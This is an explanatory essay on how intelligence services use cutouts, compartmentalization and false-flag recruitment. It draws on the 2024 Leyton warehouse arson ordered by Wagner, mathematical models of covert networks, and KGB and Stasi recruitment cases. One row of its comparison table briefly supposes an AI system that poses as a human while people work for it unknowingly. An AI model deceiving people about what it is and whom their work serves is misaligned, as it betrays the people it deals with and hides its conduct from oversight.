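# Cutouts, compartmentalization and false-flag tasking in intelligence history

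## Who knows what in an agent network

In espionage, a cutout is an intermediary between two people who keeps either from identifying the other. Compartmentalization is the broader practice of telling people only what they need to know for their task, so that anyone arrested can reveal little. False-flag tasking is getting people to do work for one party while they believe they are working for another. Intelligence services used all three during the Second World War and the Cold War, and European governments now accuse Russia of using similar methods to hire saboteurs through messaging apps.

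In a recent case, three young men and a driver went to an industrial estate in Leyton, east London, late on the evening of 20 March 2024, and the three set fire to a warehouse. The firms inside shipped goods to Ukraine, including humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment. The fire hurt nobody and did about £1.3 million of damage. The order came from the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation that Russia's leadership had taken under direct control the year before, as the judge set out in the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025). The three men did not know they were working for Wagner, as their prosecutors stated in the Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation*.

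This case includes all the main roles in an agent network. The *principal* is the party whose ends the network serves, here Wagner and, behind it, the Russian state. A *handler* directs agents for the principal. The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* calls the handler a "case officer", a professional who recruits and manages agents, but here the handler appeared only as two Telegram names, "Privet Bot" and "Lucky Strike". An *agent* carries out tasks for a service without being one of its officers. (The CIA uses the word only for people who spy on their own country, which is too narrow to cover arson.) Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicestershire who had contacted Wagner over Telegram, was an agent, and so were the three men at the warehouse, though they didn't know it.

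Earl was also a *cutout*, because he stood between the Telegram names and everyone else. This protected the people above him well but hardly protected those below him. Detectives took 56 gigabytes of data from his phone, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed*. His messages showed whom he had recruited, and whom that man had recruited in turn. But the detectives found Wagner only as an account with usernames, and the judge remarked that the operation had put no Russian at risk of capture.

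### Four kinds of ignorance

An intermediary can be unaware of several things. They may not know who the principal is, as was the case for the three fire-setters. They may not know what the task is for. Jake Reeves, whom Earl asked to find people for the job, arranged the fire without knowing what was in the warehouse, and later said that someone online had told him the victim was a "bad person". An intermediary may also not know who else is involved, because cutouts are used to keep participants from learning about each other. Or they may not know that there is a hidden principal, and may think it is an ordinary job or an ordinary crime.

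People in an agent network often know whom they work for but not what they are handling, or the reverse. A courier can know exactly which service employs him and have no idea what is in the package. The entry for "courier" in Mark Reagan's *Counterintelligence Glossary* (2014), a retired army colonel's collection of mostly official American definitions, allows for this. By contrast, most of the staff of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned, knew their products and colleagues but thought they worked for a normal company.

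Roughly, and with exceptions inside every group, the main cases sort like this:

| Who is in the dark | Knows whose ends the work serves? | Knows what the task is for? | Knows who else takes part? | Knows that there is a hidden principal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London fire-setters, 2024 | No | No | Partly | Apparently not |
| Courier or cutout in a cell network | Usually | Often not | No | Yes |
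| Recruit under a false flag | No, believes in the wrong one | Misled | No | Knows of a secret employer, but the wrong one |
| Most staff of Crypto AG | No | No | Partly | No |
| Attacker taking orders by app from a terrorist organiser abroad | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| London headquarters in the Englandspiel | No | No | No | No |
| German handlers in the Double Cross System | No | No | No | No |
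| Followers in resistance groups that communist security services ran | No | No | Partly | No |
| Person working for an AI system that poses as a human | No | Varies | No | No |

The two wartime rows look odd because the uninformed party was an intelligence service rather than a hired agent. In the Englandspiel, German counter-intelligence in the occupied Netherlands answered London over captured agents' radios. The British did much the same to Germany in the Double Cross System. The limited contact that lets a principal keep its agents ignorant can also let an opponent who gains control of those agents keep the principal ignorant.

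### Witting, unwitting and in between

Intelligence officers call a person "witting" if he or she knows of the hidden connection, and "unwitting" otherwise. American agencies have never fully agreed on what a witting person must know. The *Counterintelligence Glossary* lists four definitions of "witting". One requires the person to know that the US government is the sponsor. Another requires the person to know the true nature of the activities, or the intelligence connections of the people involved. The military's joint dictionary requires knowledge of a fact and also of its link to intelligence work, while an Air Force manual requires only knowledge of "certain aspects" of a clandestine organisation.

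The definition of "witting" that requires knowledge of true nature *or* connections has a counterpart for "unwitting" with the same "or", so a courier who knows the sponsor but not the contents of the package counts as both. It is clearer to use "unwitting" only for someone who does not know that he or she serves a hidden principal, and to name the other kinds of ignorance separately. Even then, a recruit under a false flag is hard to classify, since he knows that he is spying for somebody.

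Awareness also comes in degrees, and the Leyton case includes most of them. The jury acquitted the driver of knowing involvement, and ChiswickW4's *Roehampton Man Cleared of Involvement in Wagner Group Attack* noted that nobody ever alleged he knew he was working for a foreign power. The three fire-setters knew they were committing a crime for money but did not know for whom. Reeves knew no more than that on the night, but within weeks he had learned who was behind Earl and kept plotting with him. Earl knew from the start that his contacts supported Russia in the war, but the judge thought he "didn't mind who [he was] doing it for".

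That indifference should be treated as a separate category between knowing and not knowing. In the judge's analogy, someone hires a burglar to steal a locked case from a cloakroom. The case might hold the attendant's lunch or medicine that a gravely ill person needs; the burglar doesn't know and doesn't much care. She used the example to argue that the harm can be graver than the burglar realises, and that he accepted that risk when he took the money. Unaware agents are usually like the burglar. They know that there is something they haven't been told, and they have decided that it is none of their business. Wilful blindness goes further, because the person suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it.

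Under Britain's National Security Act 2023, conduct for a foreign power meets the Act's "foreign power condition" if the person knows of the connection, or "ought reasonably to know" of it given the other things he or she knows. The Act therefore treats people who know enough to infer the connection, but decline to, as if they knew of it. The prosecution did not try to use that test against Reeves and the fire-setters over the arson. The rule on terrorism is harsher. The judge held that an offence can have a terrorist connection even if the offender does not know of it. She counted that connection against all five men she sentenced for the fire, though less heavily against the four who had not known.

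An agent can thus have his own reasons not to ask. Reeves received three years on top of his arson sentence for later agreeing to take money from Wagner when he knew, or should have known, where it came from.

### Two meanings of "false flag"

A false-flag recruitment deceives the recruit about who they are working for. An officer of a hostile service might pose as a citizen of a friendly country, so that the target hands over secrets believing they are going to an ally. In a false-flag attack, one party carries out the attack and arranges the evidence so that investigators and the public blame another. The CIA glossary puts both under a single entry, but newspapers tend to mean the attack when they use the term.

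False-flag attacks and false-flag recruitment can occur separately. The people who carry out a false-flag attack may know whom they serve, and a false-flag recruit may spend years copying documents without any attack taking place. As far as the court record shows, the Leyton fire involved neither. Nobody tried to blame another country for the fire or told the fire-setters that they were working for one, and the fire-setters heard nothing about the principal.

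### Why a service wants people not to know

The most obvious reason to limit what an agent knows is that a captured person cannot reveal what he never knew. According to an Air Force manual in the *Counterintelligence Glossary*, this is the whole purpose of a cutout, who prevents "contact and recognition" between particular members of a service. Governments apply the same logic internally. A directive that President Ronald Reagan issued in January 1985 limited knowledge of American covert action policy to the smallest possible number of people. People can also reveal secrets without being captured. Once Reeves learned that he was dealing with Wagner, he boasted about it to a close friend.

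When agents lower down don't know who they are working for, the principal can deny involvement more easily, because agents who are put on trial can't contradict the denial. In American usage, a clandestine operation hides the act, while a covert one hides the sponsor. With a warehouse fire that takes eight fire engines to fight, only the sponsor can be hidden. A 1948 National Security Council directive defined covert operations as ones planned so that, if they were discovered, the US government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility".

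A foreign intelligence service also has to keep quiet or lie about its role when it wants help from people who would do a job for a stranger but not for the service. It is doubtful that this mattered much in Leyton. The Central Criminal Court heard that Mensah, the fire-setter whom Reeves had recruited, was ready to consider similar work once he knew the background. Reeves also kept talking to Earl about new attacks, although the judge accepted that he may only have been trying to get his unpaid fee for the first one. Knowing who the client is may make little difference to recruits who will commit arson for cash. It should matter far more to people whose task looks innocent, because knowing the truth would turn a legal errand into a crime.

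Keeping agents ignorant has drawbacks for the principal. Wagner's people thought the fire was clumsy and apparently refused to pay Earl the full price. Better-informed men may or may not have done it better, but a person who doesn't know what a job is for can't easily tell which parts of it matter. Each case therefore raises the questions of what problems the ignorance caused the principal and how it ended.

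### How far to trust the record

The answers depend on trials, archives, memoirs and training manuals, which are a poor sample of what intelligence services have done.

Trials are the clearest example of a skewed record, since a trial needs an arrest. Sahuquillo reported in *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (2026) that researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism and the think tank Globsec counted 151 known operations linked to Russia in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, and identified 172 people who took part. About 95% of those people had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Moscow denies the accusations, and the researchers think the true total is higher. The 95% figure probably overstates the share of amateurs among everyone involved, because trained officers are presumably harder to identify than amateurs, some of whom livestream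 their own arson. And since nobody knows how many operations went unnoticed, these figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Defendants also have a reason to claim ignorance. Ashton Evans, another of Earl's contacts, told police that he had only been misleading Earl to get a refund on some bad drugs, but the jury convicted him of failing to disclose what he knew about terrorist acts. Earl presented himself as a victim of online grooming, but the judge reread his messages and did not believe him. The three fire-setters' ignorance is better established, because the prosecution accepted it. Even for this small network, official accounts disagree about who recruited whom. The Crown Prosecution Service says Reeves recruited all three men, whereas the judge said he recruited Mensah, who then invited the other two.

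Intelligence files sometimes contain lies that the service planted itself. In a practice called "eyewash", an officer records that a target turned down an offer when the target actually accepted, so that nobody who reads the file will learn of the new source. Intercepted messages avoid this problem but are very incomplete. The American Venona project deciphered parts of the Soviet intelligence traffic of the 1940s, but 178 Russian code names were still unidentified as of 2014, according to the *Counterintelligence Glossary*.

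Spying can also go undetected for years, so a run of arrests doesn't show that spies are being caught promptly. The American press named 1985 the "Year of the Spy" after one such run, but one of those arrested, the former CIA analyst Larry Wu-tai Chin, was charged with spying for China since 1952. Other serious spying operations began in 1985 and came to light only much later.

Memoirs and official histories lean the other way, towards work that someone was proud of. The public learned of the Double Cross System largely through a book by a man who had helped to run it, and of the Englandspiel through inquiries into a disaster. Both are well documented, but an operation that was neither a triumph nor a scandal might have left almost no record. The gap is probably widest for unwitting people, since someone who carried a parcel for an intelligence service and never found out can't write about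 it.

Training manuals and official definitions have a different weakness. They describe how things ought to work. In theory, a cutout keeps two people from ever recognising each other. But in the Leyton case, Reeves recruited Mensah on Earl's behalf, and Mensah was in direct contact with Earl before the fire.

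## How cutouts and cells limit what one arrest reveals

Drawing a network as a graph helps show how much one arrest can reveal. Each person is a point, and a line joins any two people who could identify each other to the police. A line doesn't mean that either person knows the principal or the purpose of the work.

A cell is a small group whose members have many links to one another but very few, ideally one, to anyone outside. A cutout is a go-between who replaces direct contact between two people. Police who arrest one of them must go through the cutout to reach the other, but if they arrest the cutout first, they are one step from both. A cutout who knows both people is therefore the weakest point of the arrangement, especially if he serves several agents, as the courier Harry Gold did for Soviet atomic espionage.

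### Thirteen people and one arrest

In a hypothetical network, an organiser directs three cell leaders, who each direct three members. Each person knows the identities of only his direct superior and subordinates. Police arrest one member. Every exposed person, starting with him, gives up each contact he knows with probability 1/2, independently of the others.

There is only one route between any two people in this tree, so the chance of exposure halves with every step. The arrested man's leader is one step away and has a 1/2 chance of exposure. The organiser and the other two members of the cell are two steps away, at 1/4 each. The other two leaders are at 1/8 and their six members at 1/16. The expected number of further exposures is therefore 1/2 + 3/4 + 2/8 + 6/16, or 1.875. (Half the time the arrested man gives up nobody and it all stops there; the other half, the average is 3.75.)

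Adding a cutout between the organiser and each leader moves everyone outside the arrested man's cell further from him. The expected number found among the same twelve people falls to 1.28, and the organiser's own risk drops from 1/4 to 1/8. But the police can also find the three cutouts, and counting them raises the expected number to 1.66. If the police start with a cutout, the organiser's risk is 1/2, four times what it is when they start with a member.

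A link can also be one-way. An organiser who hires through an anonymous account may know who his cell leaders are, while they know only a username. If the leaders can't identify him, a member's arrest exposes one other person on average and never anyone outside the cell. This limits exposure better than the cutouts do, without adding anyone else the police could arrest. Wagner had roughly this arrangement with Earl in the Leyton case. However, it protects only the organiser, and if the police catch him, they can still trace every link down from him.

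| Arrangement of the thirteen people | Expected further exposures after a member's arrest | Chance that the organiser is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Superiors can identify subordinates, never the reverse | 0 | 0 |
| Tree, but leaders can't identify the organiser | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tree with a cutout above each leader | 1.28 | 1/8 |
| Plain tree | 1.875 | 1/4 |
| Tree with cutouts, cell members all know each other | 2.74 | 3/16 |
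| Tree, cell members all know each other | 3.84 | 3/8 |
| Everyone knows everyone | 11.99 | Nearly 1 |

The rows where cell members know each other are probably the most realistic, since people who carry out a job together usually meet.

The probability of 1/2 is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. At 9/10, the plain tree loses 8.7 people on average and the tree with cutouts loses 7.6. At a probability of 1, both lose all twelve, because a cutout only lengthens the route. Seized phones raise the probability, as Earl's did for the people below him. Against an opponent who can read everything on a phone, only a missing line or a one-way line gives much protection.

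The probability also changes with the network's shape. In *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) treat that shape as a response to the legal limits on interrogation and to how much the authorities can extract from detainees.

The model also leaves out time. People who hear of an arrest can run, and each extra step gives them longer to do it. *Optimizing topological cascade resilience based on the structure of terrorist networks* (Gutfraind, 2009) reports that the authorities already held some members of the 9/11 network before the attacks but did not interrogate them in time to find the rest. The model does not explain how the first arrest happens, nor does it account for informers and people who go to the police voluntarily. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate that risk from the number of people who share a secret.

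### What secrecy costs in coordination

In the plain tree, a message from the organiser reaches a member in two steps, and a message between members of different cells takes four. With cutouts, the same messages take three and six steps. Everyone who passes a message on can delay or garble it.

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, asked which shape strikes the best balance. Their formulas appear in *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019). For a network of n people, the information measure is

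I = n(n − 1) / (sum of the distances from each person to every other).

It equals 1 when everyone knows everyone, and it shrinks as messages have further to travel. The secrecy measure is

S = sum over all people of α × u,

where α is the chance that a given person is the one the authorities detect, and u is the share of the network that stays hidden when they do. The best network has the highest product of S and I.

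In the simplest case, everyone is equally likely to be detected, and the authorities discover each of the detected person's contacts with probability p. If p is high, the best shape is a star, in which everybody knows one central person and nobody else. If p is low, everyone should know everyone. For the thirteen people above, these two shapes tie at p = 1/2, with a score of 0.46. The tree of three cells scores only 0.31. The tree and the star both have twelve links, so they are equally secret by this measure, but the tree scores lower because messages have further to travel.

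This surprising result depends on the assumption that exposure stops after one step. When exposed people can expose others, as in the worked example, the star loses an average of 3.25 people after a member's arrest, and the tree loses 1.875.

Lindelauf and his co-authors get shapes closer to real clandestine networks when they assume that well-connected people are more likely to be detected. The person at the centre of a star is then a liability, and the best shapes are wheels and "reinforced rings", in which each person knows both neighbours in a circle and a few others further round it. For thirteen people, a ring in which everyone also knows the two people five places away scores 0.37, against 0.30 for the star and 0.27 for the tree.

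Gutfraind modelled exposure spreading in the same way as the worked example, and cells did much better. He compared six designs with 180 people each and scored them on a weighted average of resilience and efficiency. With slightly more weight on resilience (0.51), star-shaped cells with some links between them scored highest. A leader at the centre of a star can stop the damage from spreading, and no two members of the cell are more than two steps apart.

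He also scored three real networks. The networks behind the 9/11 attacks and the 2004 Madrid train bombings did very well when a captured person had less than about a 0.2 probability of exposing each contact, but rapidly got worse above that level. The Francs-tireurs et Partisans, a French resistance organisation built from teams of three fighters in a strict hierarchy, did better at intermediate risks, but its long chains made it inefficient.

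When Gutfraind slightly changed the weight given to survival against effectiveness, to 0.49, several designs changed completely. Above a certain level of risk, the best version was one where everyone knew everyone, because secrecy would have reduced effectiveness too much to be worthwhile. He compares this to non-violent movements that organise openly under severe repression because openness helps them to recruit. The best structure can therefore depend on a small difference in how much a group values survival over effectiveness, and it's hard to see how an outsider would measure that.

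### Contacts as a hold over people

Contacts also help enforce promises. A criminal group can't sue a member who cheats, so it needs another hold over him. In *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006), this hold is information. If Ann tells Bob something incriminating about herself, Bob can punish her if she stops cooperating. But if the authorities catch Bob, they catch Ann too. Catching Ann doesn't expose Bob, because she doesn't know his secrets.

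Their small example has four people. The organisation gains 1 for each person who gives someone else information about himself, and loses 2 for each person the authorities detect. Two of the four each have a 1/4 chance of being successfully investigated, and the other two have a higher chance, β. Up to β = 7/16, the best structure is two separate pairs. Above that, two risky people in a pair are too likely to expose each other, so they should both confide in the safer pair instead, which becomes a hub.

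If investigators watch everyone in a group equally, the group may split into pairs. In that case, the investigators would do better not to watch one person at all, because the group would then organise itself around that person in a hierarchy that cooperates less well.

The Earl case also suggests that agents lose leverage when their principal uses an anonymous account. Earl had only usernames, so he had little to threaten Wagner with when it apparently underpaid him. An agent who understands this in advance may want to be paid first.

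Leaders have another reason to put people between themselves and the rest of the network, because investigators often look for whoever seems most central. In *On the Construction of Covert Networks*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2017) designed a network in which the leaders sit behind an inner circle of "captains", who pass on the leaders' influence. Every captain ranks above every leader on the three standard measures of centrality, so the captains serve as decoys as well as cutouts. It is unknown whether any real inner circle has this structure, and Waniek and colleagues had no data to check it.

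### What real conspiracies looked like

The best-known evidence comes from American makers of heavy electrical equipment, including General Electric and Westinghouse, which secretly fixed prices in the 1950s. Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner (1993) reconstructed who had dealt with whom in three of the price-fixing rings, for switchgear, transformers and turbines. Turbines involved the most complicated decisions. In a legal business, complicated work tends to go better when it is decentralised, but the turbine ring was the most centralised of the three, according to Open Science ASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*. Baker and Faulkner concluded that secret organisations don't follow the same logic of efficiency as legal ones.

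Decentralisation didn't protect people from conviction either. Deep involvement in a conspiracy raised the chance of a guilty verdict most, followed by taking part in a decentralised ring. Top executives were at greater risk in the centralised ring, perhaps because the other two had a buffer between the levels of command. This fits the cutout's purpose quite well, since a buffer can protect the people at the top even when the group as a whole does badly. But the evidence covers only three rings in one industry, all from a conspiracy that the authorities had broken.

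It is also hard to infer a motive from a network's shape. Ponce and Roldán (2017), in *How a cartel operates*, found that a cartel of graphite electrode makers was decentralised and had few of the possible contacts within it. They suggest that its designers may have been protecting themselves, but a cartel might also have few contacts because it doesn't need many.

Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit (2007) thought the balance between speed and secrecy depended on how often a group has to act. Drug traffickers need regular income, so they accept more exposure in order to reach each other quickly. Terrorists may spend years preparing one attack, so they can be slow and careful. The explanation is plausible, but Manzi and Calderoni (2026) write in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* that later evidence doesn't consistently show a divide between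 terrorist and criminal networks.

Some of the evidence on terrorists points the other way. The 2019 review describes a study of the cells behind five attacks in South East Asia and the Madrid bombings. The cells all became denser as their attacks approached, and they don't seem to have reorganised much for secrecy. One suggested explanation is that people who feel safe and are busy preparing an attack won't put effort into rearranging who talks to whom. If so, the optimal shapes are a poor guide to what investigators will find, at least until a group feels threatened.

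### Control needs contact and records

Except for Baccara and Bar-Isaac's, the models above assume that someone chooses the network's shape and that its members then do their jobs. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro thinks the difficulty lies with the members. His *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013) applies the principal-agent problem from economics, in which someone who acts on another's behalf has his own aims and the person he acts for can't fully see what he is doing. A company deals with this through supervision, accounts and contracts. A secret group can't enforce contracts in court, and supervision and accounts both create evidence.

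Shapiro argues that terrorist leaders often accept that danger because their recruits tend to be undisciplined and, without close control, carry out attacks that damage the cause. In an article that Boing Boing (2013) summarised, he described leaders from the IRA to al-Qaeda who kept detailed records of who was paid, what they were planning and how they spent the money. When the authorities capture such leaders, the organisation often unravels.

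The Di Lauro clan, a drug-trafficking group in Naples, had a similar problem. Italian police seized 172 of its ledgers, which recorded cocaine transactions by retailer and type of drug. Seizing a ledger reveals as much as arresting someone who knows every retailer listed in it and names them all.

If Shapiro is right, cutouts have drawbacks beyond the extra steps they add. A principal who works through a cutout hears about the job only from him, and he may want to exaggerate his success or pocket part of the fee. To check up on him, the principal has to open another channel to the people below, which restores some of the links the cutout was meant to remove.

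Manzi and Calderoni used the records from the Naples investigation to build one of the newest tests of the trade-off. Their simulated trafficking group starts with 44 members and runs for five years. "Secure" groups recruit people they trust, keep smaller stocks and wait for better conditions before they buy. "Efficient" groups recruit for skill, deal in larger quantities and tolerate more risk. Without any large police operation, about 85% of the efficient groups lasted the full five years, against fewer than half of the secure ones. They then had the police make one round of mass arrests after two years:

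| Share of members arrested | Efficient groups that survived | Secure groups that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.1% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 15.2% |
| 40% | 19.2% | 14.9% |
| 60% | 10.4% | 12.4% |

Caution put a group at a disadvantage unless the police were arresting more than half its members. About 97% of collapses happened when a group could no longer support itself, often because arrests had weakened it.

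In the simulation, secure groups did better when Manzi and Calderoni assumed that police would pay them less attention. Secure groups then faced about one large operation on average, against 2.5 for efficient groups, and survived more often at every level of arrests except 10%. Manzi and Calderoni argue that without this assumption, efficient groups would win automatically. That is reasonable, but it means the result mostly shows how large the benefit of staying hidden has to be for secure groups to do better.

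The simulation has a bigger gap when it comes to cutouts and cells. The simulated police arrest people at random, so one arrest never leads to another. The simulation therefore tests whether caution pays for itself in a drug business, but not whether compartmentalization achieves its main purpose of limiting what one arrest reveals.

A direct test would need good maps of both the networks that survived and those that failed, and such maps are hard to get. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) points out that researchers can't survey a covert network as they would an ordinary one, and that it can be unclear who belongs to it, since members also have legitimate ties to outsiders. An unwitting courier may be the only link between two cells and still be missing from any map of the network.

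## Recruiting people under a false flag

The fire-setters in Leyton were willing to work for someone they knew nothing about. Officials with access to secrets usually want to know who is asking, and many would refuse if they knew. A recruiter using a false flag therefore claims to work for someone the official would be willing to help.

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, taught false-flag recruitment from its own past cases. Michael Weiss's *The Lubyanka Files* presents 29 KGB training manuals from 1965 to 1989. One, a 90-page text from 1965 by two KGB officers, follows a single false-flag recruitment in Austria from beginning to end.

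### The adviser who turned down Moscow's money

*Summaries of Newly Obtained KGB Training Manuals* (Weiss, 2019) describes the target as a young foreign affairs adviser in the Austrian president's office who prepared its business with the Soviet Union. The manual names him as Hans Adolf Baumgarten, code-named "Adviser". He often met ministers and foreign diplomats through his wife's family. He also had debts, partly because his wife wanted to dress as well as her older sister.

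The KGB offered Baumgarten money around the end of the 1950s, and he refused, saying he respected the Soviet Union but did not love it. An officer who reviewed the failure noticed that Baumgarten's father came from Bavaria and that he viewed Germany favourably. Baumgarten hated Hitler, but he admired the new West German democracy and thought Austria should join it, according to The Interpreter's *How a Soviet Triple Agent Recruited New Spies in the West* (2020). So the KGB tried again, this time claiming to act for West Germany.

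The recruiter, "Safo", was an ethnic German from the Volga who had worked for Soviet intelligence since before the German invasion. During the war he joined German military intelligence on Moscow's orders. He later settled in Austria as a journalist. West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, learned of his wartime work for Germany and hired him, without realising that he worked for the Soviets. This made him an unusually good false-flag recruiter, because if Baumgarten had been able to check, he would have turned out to be a real BND employee.

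Safo first met Baumgarten at an Alpine hotel. He brought a journalist, Krantzl, who knew Baumgarten slightly, but didn't tell him Baumgarten was staying there, so that Krantzl would notice Baumgarten and offer to introduce them himself. Safo had forgotten to confirm that it was the right hotel, but it was. He then paid too much attention to Baumgarten's wife and had to convince Baumgarten that he meant nothing by it. After the holiday, Safo arranged to run into the couple at the opera, and Baumgarten soon invited him home.

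Money entered the relationship when Safo used what Baumgarten had told him in articles for a conservative West German newspaper and offered him part of the fee. Baumgarten protested, then took it. Although no one had yet mentioned intelligence, he was now giving a journalist inside information for money and hiding this from his employer.

At this point Safo's West German boss learned how much time he was spending with Baumgarten, and ordered him to recruit Baumgarten for the BND. The KGB had to abandon its slow approach and recruit Baumgarten within two weeks, without the BND finding out. Safo told Baumgarten that he was recruiting him for West Germany, and told the BND that Baumgarten had refused. As proof he sent the BND a doctored tape. He had asked Baumgarten whether he would have collaborated with the Gestapo during the war, recorded his angry refusal, and spliced it so that it seemed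 to be about the BND.

Baumgarten was furious at the offer and accused Safo of luring him in with newspaper work. He gave way in return for a payment worth half his official salary and the promise that his family could move to West Germany if necessary. He now thought he was a West German agent, although the West Germans believed he had turned them down.

### What a flag allows a service to ask for

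The recruitment worked, but much of the information it produced was of little use to Moscow. A man who thinks he is spying for Bonn will become suspicious if he is asked about things Bonn has no reason to care about. According to The Interpreter's essay, Safo could therefore ask about Austria's relations with the Eastern bloc, which Moscow hardly needed to hear about, but not about Austria's relations with the West. In Weiss's earlier summary, Baumgarten reported mostly on Austrian attitudes to Germany and less often on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The two accounts disagree about which subjects were off limits, but in both the false flag limited what Moscow could ask.

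This applies to any false-flag recruit. He is only useful for things that he can get, that the real principal wants, and that the pretended principal would plausibly want too. The flag most likely to win him over may leave very little that meets all three conditions. (Handlers who hire saboteurs over Telegram without naming any employer avoid the problem, but they need recruits who don't ask.)

To get more out of Baumgarten, the KGB had to tell him something closer to the truth. Its officers considered arranging a posting for him to the Austrian embassy in Moscow, giving him a new handler, or threatening him. But Baumgarten might have gone to his own government, and if he had a new handler by then, he could have exposed two Soviet agents instead of one.

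They settled on a deception in which Safo spent months pretending to lose faith in the BND. He complained that it was full of old Nazis, and feigned black moods and drunken remorse at serving the wrong side. Baumgarten's confidence in West Germany weakened, though he never quite changed his mind. Then a KGB colonel who spoke good Bavarian German joined the two men at a safe house. There Safo, who had worked for Moscow all along, pretended to confess that he had gone over to the Russians and handed them his files, including Baumgarten's reports.

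The two men played Baumgarten the doctored tape and explained that the BND had no record of him as an agent. He therefore couldn't appeal to the West Germans for protection, because they had evidence that he'd refused to work for them. He agreed to work for the KGB after five hours of argument. He then missed his meetings, stayed away from work and spent five days in bed, while KGB watchers made sure he hadn't contacted Austrian intelligence.

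He did go back to spying. In Weiss's summary, he asked the KGB to spare him ideological lectures because he was helping only under blackmail, but in the later essay he is open to learning about the Soviet view of the world. The first version is easier to believe because he had just taken to his bed for a week.

The false flag got Baumgarten to incriminate himself. He would never have given the KGB blackmail material if he had known the KGB was collecting it. Weiss wonders whether the Soviets might have got what they needed more easily by being diplomatic. Perhaps they could have, but the straightforward approach had already failed once.

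Nobody can corroborate any of this, because the names are false. Jan Neuman, a former officer of the FSB, one of the KGB's successors, told The Interpreter that the manual is genuine and that the FSB's academy still teaches from it. The essay also argues that the KGB had little reason to invent a story that outsiders would never read. That is fair, but a genuine manual can still contain an improved story. Its writers wanted to teach a method, so they would have picked a success and left out whatever spoiled it.

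### Why the KGB seldom managed it

The Interpreter's *Notes on False Flags in US Institutions in North Africa* (2018) summarises a secret KGB survey from 1988 on how to recruit people who worked at American embassies and other offices in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia. In theory, these were good places for false flags, because Americans there rarely wanted anything to do with Soviet citizens but would happily meet many of the other foreigners living there. Yet the KGB's analysts admitted that its stations used false flags "very rarely".

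The main obstacle to KGB false-flag recruitment was reportedly a shortage of people who could pose as working for another country or organization. A Soviet diplomat can't easily pass for a French businessman, so the KGB needed a "recruiter agent", an existing agent trained to recruit others. Between 1980 and 1983, KGB officers personally recruited more than 80% of the agents in the network, while recruiter agents recruited only 15%. The share recruited under a false flag was presumably smaller still, since recruiter agents could also tell recruits they were working for Moscow. Finding and training a recruiter agent took two to three years, and it could take considerably longer for the agent to produce anything.

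The analysts wanted the flag to fit the recruiter's real life. A Frenchman with a senior job at the engineering company Alstom, which competed with American firms, could recruit American economic officials in the company's name. An Arab recruiter should share the target's ethnic group and branch of Islam. Local citizens seldom succeeded in recruiting Americans, who in the KGB's opinion looked down on them, so Europeans were better. The list of possible flags included governments, oil companies, banks, nationalist parties and Palestinian organisations. Someone who would never spy for a foreign state may not mind selling office gossip to a firm.

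Even a suitable recruiter could spoil the operation. One agent, a newspaper correspondent, befriended an employee of an American office but kept finding excuses not to make the offer. He eventually confessed that he didn't dare reveal himself to a man who trusted him. Another, a local businessman, approached an American secretary in the name of a European firm, and useful information began to arrive. He falsely told his KGB handler that he was sleeping with her, a lie he later put down to male pride. When she saw the chance of a good marriage, she lost interest in him and the information stopped.

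His handler could not easily check. Anyone who works through a cutout has this problem, but a false flag makes it worse, because the handler can't visit the recruit without exposing the deception.

In another case, a Middle Eastern man who recruited others for the KGB passed its tests for six years. In one test, the KGB sent him packages designed to show whether anyone had opened them. Two years after he left the country, the KGB obtained documents proving that local intelligence had planted him from the start.

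### Lovers and allies

To gain trust, East Germany's foreign intelligence service sent men, known as Romeos, to start relationships with West German secretaries and other women whose jobs gave them access to secrets. Some of the men revealed which service they worked for, some told the women nothing, and some used a false flag. In his memoir *Man Without a Face* (1997), Markus Wolf, who ran the service for most of its existence, describes an agent who posed as a Danish officer to win over a devout Catholic woman working for NATO. Denmark was an ally, so helping it didn't feel like treason. When her conscience troubled her anyway, the service sent someone posing as a priest.

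The NZ Herald has a similar story, in which a former nun refused to sleep with her Romeo unless they married. The service took the couple to a chapel in Copenhagen, where East German agents played the priest and the groom's mother. The two stories may well be versions of the same case.

The historian Gunnar Take has traced the programme's origins through a 1974 thesis he found in the archive of the Stasi, the East German secret police to which Wolf's service belonged. The model case was Herbert Söhler, an estate agent and former Nazi officer who courted Margarete Breitbach, a secretary in the West German chancellor's office. In 1959, seriously ill and about to leave for good, he told her that he had been loosely involved in a plot to kill Hitler and now spied for the Red Army, when he actually spied for the Stasi. Take's account leaves unclear why Söhler lied about which communist service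 he worked for, but a soldier with a heroic past may have been easier to forgive than an East German secret policeman.

Breitbach cried, told Söhler that she loved him all the same, and agreed to spy. But her loyalty was to him. Once he had gone, she gave a new handler minor information for a few months, then left her job and married a former boyfriend.

Maddrell writes in *Cooperation between the HVA and the KGB, 1951-89* that Soviet services had long favoured sexual blackmail, but people recruited that way often provided intelligence for only a short time. Wolf thought agents recruited through romance would last longer, and the KGB was impressed enough to copy him. According to the Herald, 12 of the 15 spies identified in the chancellor's office between 1949 and 1989 worked for the Stasi, and most of the 12 were women whom Romeos had recruited.

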